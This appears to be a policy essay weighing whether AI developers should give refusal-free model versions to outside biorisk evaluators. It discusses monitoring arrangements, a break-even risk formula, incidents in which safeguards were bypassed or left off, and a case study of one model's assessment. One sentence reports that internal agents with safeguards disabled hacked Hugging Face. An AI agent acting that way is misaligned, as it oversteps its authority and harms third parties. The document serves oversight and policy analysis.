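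A third party offers more independence. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. This shows that a developer will open sensitive records to an outsider after something has gone wrong. That is a different task from permanently keeping every evaluator's records, which would make the third party an attractive target for spies. METR would also be an awkward choice because it tests the same developers' models and could see competing evaluators' tests.

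Automated alerts avoid storing the text, but their usefulness depends on what triggers them. Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 dangerous-looking prompts, of which 10 are real misuse. If a filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 50 is genuine. The figures could be worse in practice, because the honest prompts are meant to look dangerous. Alerts work better when they are triggered by behaviour that no honest test requires, such as a login from an unknown computer, a connection to a forbidden address or a session outside the agreed dates.

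A guarded room makes it harder for evaluators to carry off outputs or share a login. Charnock and colleagues point to industries that already use on-site document rooms, escorts and staff screening. Evaluators working on the developer's premises have to trust that the developer's computers are not recording their questions, while a developer whose model is tested in a classified government room has to trust officials it can't supervise.

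A secure enclave could protect both sides' secrets, because the developer can't read the questions and the evaluator can't copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to run before people can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave would also hide harmful questions from a dishonest employee of the evaluator, so it would have to contain a monitor whose rules both sides had approved in advance.

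For a private evaluator using an API, the most workable arrangement is probably for the developer to keep only technical data, such as login times, network addresses and traffic volume, and for the evaluator to encrypt the full transcripts and store them for at least a year. A third party would hold the key. After an alert or a complaint, the third party could open the relevant part of the transcripts, and the developer would see the test questions only if the third party found evidence of misuse. Agencies that work on classified networks could not easily give a private body that role, so a government inspector outside the testing team would have to take it on.

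## Whether the knowledge gained is worth the added risk

Lending a helpful-only model to an outside evaluator adds a small chance of serious harm in exchange for a small chance of a better decision. In its simplest form, the comparison favours sharing when:

*p* × *A* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the test corrects a decision the developer would otherwise have got wrong, and *A* is the harm that the correction prevents. The added chance that someone misuses or leaks the model is *q*, and *L* is the harm that would follow. Sharing is worth the risk only if *q* is no higher than the break-even point, *p* × *A* ÷ *L*.

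Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an evaluator receives a copy of the model's weights. The test has a 2% chance of correcting a decision, and correcting it would avert one tenth of the harm a leak would cause. Sharing is then worth the risk if the added chance of a leak is below 0.02 × 0.1, which is 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

Restricting the evaluator's access changes the result:

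| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of correcting a decision | Harm averted ÷ harm from misuse or a leak | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | 2% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Queries only, four weeks | 2% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Queries only, four weeks, refusals removed in one field | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| Queries only, one week | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

With query access, a dishonest user can exploit the model only until the developer cuts them off, so the assumed harm in the table is a fifth as large. Removing refusals in only one field halves that figure without making a test in that field less informative.

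Shortening access is less clearly an improvement because it also makes the test less likely to find anything. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, and often find only obvious problems. If the chance of misuse is 0.8% over four weeks and 0.2% over one, both tests are worth running at the table's values. But if limiting the test to one week cut the chance of correcting a decision to 0.2%, the break-even point would fall to 0.1%, and the one-week test would no longer be worth the risk.

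### Why the numbers are uncertain

A 2% chance of correction could come from a 10% chance that the developer's assessment is wrong, a 50% chance that the outside test reveals the error, and a 40% chance that the developer then acts on it. The chance that the developer acts may be lower if it has already taken precautions. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic added protections against novel biological weapons to Claude Mythos 5 even though it judged the model to be below the relevant threshold. An outside finding that the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed less.

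Results also have to be clear enough to act on. The research group Epoch AI reviewed developers' reports on their biological risk evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other kinds of test, it found that the reports gave too little information to work out what the measured performance meant. Removing a model's refusals doesn't supply that information.

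The chance of a leak is no easier to estimate. There are only a handful of known cases in which outsiders had a helpful-only model, too few to distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 10% one. Even if every leak became public, it would take about 1,500 evaluations without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 0.2% per evaluation.

Estimates of the possible harm vary even more. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers, among other dangers, a well-resourced group developing a novel biological weapon. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplied together, these figures give a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group, a 400-fold range. thezvi thinks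 several of the estimates are too low.

Some of this uncertainty cancels out, because the severity of an attack affects both *A* and *L*. The number of dangerous people each error would help matters more. A mistaken release could give millions of customers access to a dangerous ability, while a dishonest evaluator might be one person with a week's access. In that case, the harm averted could be larger than the harm from misuse, and the break-even point would be higher than any in the table. If stolen weights spread widely, the harm from misuse would grow and the break-even point would fall.

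The comparison also changes as more evaluators get the model. If each evaluation has an independent 0.2% risk of a leak, twenty evaluations have a 3.9% chance of at least one. But the twentieth evaluator is much less likely than the first to find something new. This favours lending the model to a few evaluators with different skills over lending it to every qualified evaluator.

The formula leaves out some benefits. Charnock and colleagues note that better access can also correct overestimates of danger, which may spare a developer needless restrictions, and can give governments and customers more confidence in the developer's claims. They acknowledge that it takes staff time and may cause delays, but think companies can probably manage these problems. They suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That inference is weak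 for helpful-only models, because a company's choice mainly reflects its own gains and losses, and a leaked model would mostly harm other people.

### How much risk sharing adds

Only the risk that sharing adds counts against it. If a developer already makes helpful-only models for its own tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, a hacker might steal one from the developer whether or not an outside evaluator has access. Developers may also keep other versions with weaker refusals. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an alignment assessment of a Claude Opus 4.6 variant "with reduced refusals".

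Other safeguards are often off inside the companies as well. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models in internal use haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). Chan called this a possible factor in some recent incidents but didn't name any. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left its safeguards off for an internal test, and the agents in that test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

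Such incidents show that keeping a less restricted model in-house doesn't make it safe, but they are a poor argument for giving it to more people. Every new holder adds accounts, computers and files to protect. The developer also has to build a way around its own safeguards, and that workaround can fail even if the evaluator does nothing wrong.

The best public example is Anthropic's eleven-month failure to run its biological filters on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The setting also switched off the logging of suspicious exchanges, The Next Web reports. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking help with a known weapon.

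Anthropic later had a Claude model search the human side of these conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is mildly reassuring about how often people misuse such access. A team of ten carefully vetted biologists looks like a small addition to 50,000 loosely vetted contractors. However, most of the contractors' conversations were short, and the models may still have had their trained refusals. Anthropic also concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely, and a developer that can overlook an exemption for 50,000 people might also overlook one for an evaluator.

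In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Claude Mythos Preview, running without its blocking biological filters. This may be the incident an anonymous source described to Bloomberg in April. Anthropic closed the route within hours of an outside tip, but it had been open for several weeks. With a helpful-only model, detecting such access quickly would matter more than responding quickly once it was detected.

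#### Trusted customers

Trusted-access programmes also weaken the case against sharing. Anthropic relaxes some of Mythos 5.1's life-science safeguards for individuals and organisations vetted through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September it planned to do the same for cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a similar programme for cyber defenders, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Customers may use these models for months, while an evaluation often lasts only days. A developer that accepts this risk for commercial and defensive work can't easily argue that a week of queries by a few specialists is too risky.

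However, the programmes keep some safeguards. Under OpenAI's configuration for defenders, Astra still fully completed very few arbitrary cyber requests. A helpful-only model would have no such limits. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help even well-resourced groups seeking biological or chemical weapons. The programmes therefore show that developers can vet outsiders and manage their access, but not that a helpful-only model would be as safe to lend as the models they now share.

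#### Public models and their safeguards

People have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards of released models, so a determined attacker may not need an evaluator's copy. Some dangerous requests get through without much effort. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model's safeguards refused only 66% of the high-risk biology prompts in one test, while the best-performing models refused over 90%.

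The attacker would still have to do more work with the public model, and would risk being noticed. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted several attempts by researchers to use Claude for biology that could help develop weapons. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other developers. If similar researchers had worked for an evaluator with a helpful-only model and zero data retention, Anthropic would have had no conversations to investigate. The cases are also a reason not to treat scientific credentials as proof of good intentions.

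The added risk is probably small when the model already exists, stays on the developer's servers and is available only to a few vetted people for a limited time. The risk is much larger when the developer makes a model specifically for the evaluation or sends out the weights.

### Alternatives to lending the model

Even a small risk is hard to justify if evaluators could answer the same question with a safer arrangement. Four alternatives could replace a general helpful-only model, at least for some tests.

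| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Outsiders with a less restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests, outsiders review the evidence | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Abilities that the developer's tests missed | None |
| Developer runs the evaluator's tests | The model's score on an independent test | What an expert would find by pursuing an unexpected answer | None |
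| Refusal-adjusted bounds on the ordinary model | Whether refusals could have changed the result | Ability on tasks the model refuses outright | None |
| Single-field variant | Abilities in that field | Abilities in other fields, or in plans that combine them | The evaluator, in one field |

#### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Reviewers can hold a developer's claims to a high standard without any access to the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material from Anthropic. The company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences.

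Reviewers can miss the same things the developer missed. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from its models as very low. The company has since raised its rating for the same period to low because the report had not considered the contractor platforms. Reviewers who saw only the evidence behind the report would probably have missed this omission too. A helpful-only model would not have helped them find it, because the problem was in Anthropic's own systems.

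A reviewer also needs to see what the public version leaves out. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft was misleading. Among other criticisms reported by The Next Web, the model called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The company's own model isn't an independent reviewer, but its criticisms show how much a review can depend on unpublished material. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of these reports but didn't request one for August.

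#### Running the evaluator's tests

If the developer runs an evaluator's test on its own helpful-only model, the evaluator can get a score without access to the model. Anthropic already does something similar with tests that SecureBio helped to write. Several of the results came from an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. On a test of evading DNA screening, Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens.

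When a developer runs its own tests, it controls the details, and small ones can change the result. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps this small, but an outsider running the test could have checked.

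Developers also decide when to stop using a test. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening evaluation because it doubts that high scores mean the designs would work biologically. SecureBio's experts had similar doubts about a design by Astra, but they could examine the answer and explain their doubts because they had run the test themselves.

Having the developer run the tests would also make them less secret. SecureBio shares some tasks with no one and checks for leaked questions by comparing models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. A developer can't run the reserved tasks without seeing them. For its other private tests, SecureBio withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train for particular questions. A developer could run those prompts and send the model's answers to SecureBio for grading, which would keep the scoring private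 but reveal the questions.

#### Bounds and single-field variants

Refusal-adjusted bounds add no expense or risk, and they work best when a model refuses few questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions on World-Class Bio, so attempting every question could have changed the result by at most 4.9 percentage points. Sharing a helpful-only model for that test would have been hard to justify.

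Bounds are useless when a model refuses a task outright, as GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate did with DNA screening. A developer could use the refusal rate to decide which tests justify a less restricted model, and share it only for those tests.

A single-field variant would then be the natural choice, although the remaining danger is in the field where the evaluator is most skilled. A virologist could still do harm with a biology-only variant. The variant might also refuse the computer work in a realistic biological task.

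### The Mythos 5.1 assessment

In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the level at which a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But they objected that the judgement relied heavily on a few experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. METR had tested the model's abilities in AI research. By contrast, OpenAI had reported outside biology evaluations of GPT-5.5 by SecureBio and CAISI.

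The internal and external experts on Anthropic's panels generally worked with a helpful-only snapshot, so a shortage of helpful-only access was not the main problem. According to the system card, Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both", though the card doesn't identify an independent evaluator of biological risks. The public record doesn't show an independent evaluator who chose the tests, interpreted the results and could publish a different conclusion.

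#### What a helpful-only model could have settled

An independent evaluator with access to the model could have consulted more experts. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third chemistry expert gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

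With so few raters, the absence of a top score is weak evidence. If one in ten qualified experts would give the model a 4, a panel of eight would have a 43% chance of including none of them, compared with 4% for a panel of 30. More raters might also have shown whether the third chemist's score reflected a real weakness or an unproductive session. The additional raters would have needed a helpful-only version of the model, because the ordinary version refuses too much of this work.

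The reviewers' main technical objection was about the model's budget in one automated test, and had little to do with refusals. The model had to analyse and design RNA sequences without knowing the rules for scoring them, and Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the field. The model could use up to one million tokens, and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. Anthropic ran this test on the final model. It could repeat the test with a larger budget, and so could an outsider without a helpful-only version.

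Another result complicates Anthropic's conclusion. In an exercise run with Frontier Design Group, teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

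Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise. This doesn't show that the model had reached CB-2, because the specialists may not have been world-leading and five teams are a small sample. But an independent assessor might have weighed this result more heavily against the poor ideas and faulty judgement that experts saw elsewhere.

#### What a review could have settled

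At minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. This is a smaller request than access to a helpful-only model. SecureBio has reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report in this way.

Such an assessor could read the experts' conversations with Mythos 5.1, examine why the chemists disagreed, and ask Anthropic to rerun the RNA test with a larger budget. That would answer most of the objections without giving the model to anyone else. But reading the transcripts would not show what the experts had failed to ask or how the model would have responded to better questions.

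Neither approach would settle whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered models that could "significantly help" groups seeking novel weapons, while the new wording covers only models that "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help such groups but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence might have led to the opposite conclusion. thezvi worries that the new definition ignores other ways a model could make novel weapons easier to develop.

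An outside test probably would not have corrected a decision in this case. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic had already given Fable 5.1, the public version, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A finding that the model had reached CB-2 might still have affected which customers received Mythos 5.1, or how closely Anthropic monitored them.

For Mythos 5.1, reviewing the full evidence was therefore the better first step. If the experts had still disagreed afterward, Anthropic could have let a few more biologists and chemists run supervised queries on the helpful-only snapshot that its own panels had already used.
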